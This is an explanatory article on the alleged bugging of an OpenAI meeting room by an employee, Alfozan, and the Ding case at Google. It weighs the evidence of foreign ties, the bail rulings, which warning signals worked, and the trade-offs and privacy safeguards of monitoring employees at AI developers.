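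In the week after the arrest, OpenAI announced that it had found the device and had no indications that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That may well be true, but those three categories don't include the spoken research results, plans and negotiations that a recorder in a meeting room would pick up.

The people who had spoken in those rooms included government officials and business partners. They needed to know which meetings someone might have recorded, so that they could change a plan, a negotiating position or a password read aloud there. A company can privately give them a list of those meetings once an arrest has removed the risk of alerting the suspect, and correct it as investigators find more files.

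### What prosecutors have and haven't shown

Intercepting conversations, the only charge so far, carries up to five years in prison. For a conviction, prosecutors need to prove that Alfozan intentionally recorded people without consent. To prove theft of trade secrets, they would have to show that he knowingly took secret information, meant someone other than OpenAI to benefit from it, and intended or knew that this would harm OpenAI. Economic espionage would require proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents.

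The public evidence of contact with Saudi Arabia is substantial. Prosecutors say he often exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the royal family, who invited him to join a Saudi AI venture and told him, "Saudi needs you more than the US!" According to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, prosecutors also say he searched OpenAI's internal tool for meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and the state AI company HUMAIN, and opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs".

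But a job offer from a royal and a collection of recordings don't prove that the royal asked for the recordings or received them. Uploading a file to Dropbox doesn't show that anyone else opened it. Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says that he has "no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and that he let investigators examine his phone.

His lawyers have ordinary explanations for several suspicious details. They said the family had bought the one-way tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation and planned to spend his parental leave in Saudi Arabia, according to KSAT's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). They also told the judge that electronic devices at his home monitored heat, water use and a cat's litter box, as Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office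 denied bail*.

The point about the tickets seems weaker now than it did in October. If Alfozan was recording conversations throughout September, he may have bought the tickets after he started. According to The National, his wife also told FBI agents that she and their son were moving back permanently and that he intended to follow eventually. His lawyers said he had always planned to return to California, where he was about to become a citizen.

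The family's departure shows how one fact can sound different depending on who describes it. Prosecutors said a Saudi military official had paid for the flight that the suspect's wife and son took the day after his arrest. Metz and Mekelburg identify the official as a naval officer who is also the wife's brother-in-law. That makes the purchase look more like a family favour, though it doesn't rule out official help, since the Saudi consulate had booked an earlier set of tickets.

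Officials in Washington talked about national security and superintelligence after the arrest, but prosecutors were more cautious in court. In mid-November they said they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. His lawyer quoted this admission in the request for release, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). A few days later prosecutors told the court that they had found trade-secret material on his computer. This doesn't necessarily contradict their earlier statement, because he could have had the material without stealing it for someone's benefit.

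In October Tse refused bail, partly because the Saudi consulate offered to pay the whole bond, so Alfozan might have had nothing to lose by fleeing. Tse allowed the release in November, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Under the terms, Alfozan must pay $500,000, and three old friends guarantee the rest. He must also wear a GPS ankle monitor, follow a curfew and stay in Northern California.

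Prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia still gave him a reason to leave. The court set his trial for 20 January 2027, although his lawyers planned to ask for a delay. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) notes that more charges could follow, as they did in Ding's case. Those charges may never come, and the bail arguments are weaker evidence than a trial would provide because nobody has yet cross-examined a witness about the recordings.

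### Did anyone choose him from compiled data?

No public evidence shows that anyone used stolen or purchased records to choose Alfozan, and they would hardly have needed to. He had a public LinkedIn profile, and in an Arabic podcast he talked about building expertise in America before returning home. He had also discussed forming a group of Saudi professionals in the Bay Area to advise companies in Saudi Arabia.

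Looking for debt would not have helped OpenAI either. CBS News reports that he earned $385,000 a year and received a $2.2 million equity grant when he joined. According to prosecutors, he told the royal that he wouldn't leave until his shares vested. If he did plan to take secrets with him, the shares gave him a reason to stay at the company longer.

### Which signals worked

Neither company caught its employee through a background check or a financial alert.

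| Possible signal | Ding | Alfozan |
|---|---|---|
| Money | An offer of a senior job at a Chinese company | High pay and valuable shares |
| Travel | Five months in China in 2022–23 | 20 trips between the US and Saudi Arabia in five years, by his lawyers' count |
| Outside work | Ran a Chinese startup while at Google | Had a public listing as a venture partner at a Riyadh investment firm |
| Data leaving the network | Google noticed an upload 18 months after the first one | Did not lead to the discovery, as far as is known |
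| Physical evidence | Footage of a colleague using his badge | A hidden recorder, then footage of him checking on it |
| What exposed the case | News of an investor conference | Discovery of the recorder |

Travel is a bad signal on its own. Four trips a year is a lot, but many immigrants with ageing parents or a new baby would make as many if they could afford it. An alert for that pattern would mostly flag people visiting their families.

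Outside work is more useful to check, and a company can ask about it without watching anyone. It can have every employee declare outside jobs, investments and advisory roles once a year, and compare the answers with public company pages and conference programmes. Ding might have lied on the form, but the lie would have been fairly easy to discover once he was pitching to investors. For someone like Alfozan, a declaration would only be a reason to ask more questions, because plenty of engineers advise investment funds and many employers allow it.

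AI developers probably also give physical searches too little attention. The board in the OpenAI recorder was on sale for $24, and limits on outgoing network data would not have stopped the device because it stored sound on a card. Regular sweeps of meeting rooms are cheap and don't reveal anything about employees' private lives.

### What monitoring costs

Monitoring software could look for the kind of internal searches that Alfozan allegedly made. Such searches are much more informative once a company knows something has happened. Suppose a developer with 5,000 employees finds a recorder that one of them planted. One innocent employee in 100 has recently asked the internal assistant about executive meeting rooms, and one in 50 passed the bugged room at the right time. If these facts are independent, about one innocent employee (4,999 × 0.01 × 0.02) fits both descriptions, along with the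 person who planted the recorder.

Investigators would then have two people to look at instead of 5,000. That is an excellent result, but it isn't enough to accuse either of them, which is why the footage from inside the room mattered. The facts also may not be independent, since an executive's assistant, for example, asks about meeting rooms and walks past them every day.

If the developer runs the same search every week when nobody has planted anything, the search will still produce about one name each time, or 52 a year, all of them innocent. Many will be the same few assistants. A developer can therefore learn most of what it needs by keeping good logs and opening them only when it has a specific reason.

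The Ding case is the best argument for more constant monitoring, but improving controls on outgoing files seems a better response to it than watching the people who handle them more closely. Ding copied files for about a year, and an alert in the first month could have saved most of them. The useful alert would have flagged confidential text leaving the network for a personal account, which software can detect without reading anyone's messages or guessing at their loyalty.

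Monitoring can also make employees less willing to come forward to the security team. If feeling watched lowered each employee's chance of reporting an approach from 20% to 15%, the chance of at least one report from ten approaches would fall from 89% to 80%. The software would have to catch enough spies to make up the difference. Staff may also move their conversations to private apps, where the company can't see them or preserve them as evidence.

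An AI developer may run the chatbot that its staff and their families use at home, and could then technically search their private conversations for signs of disloyalty. Prosecutors haven't named the chatbot in Alfozan's case. A developer shouldn't search such accounts on its own initiative, because it would be treating customers as suspects based on whom they married. It should release these records only when the law requires it. Investigators should also be careful with covert recording, since a hidden camera that captures sound could break the kind of law Alfozan was charged under.

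The harm to a wrongly accused employee is hard to reverse. Alfozan lost his job on the day of his arrest and spent almost seven weeks in jail, while newspapers around the world printed his name beside the word "spy". If a jury acquits him, most people who read those reports will never hear about it. His lawyer has also asked the public not to make assumptions about him because he is Saudi, and other Saudi engineers may face the same assumptions whatever the verdict.

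A developer can limit these harms by telling staff in advance what it logs, how long it keeps the logs and who can open them. Two people should approve each search of an employee's records, one of them from outside the security team, and the system should log that search too. Once a year the developer could tell everyone how many searches it made and how many found wrongdoing.
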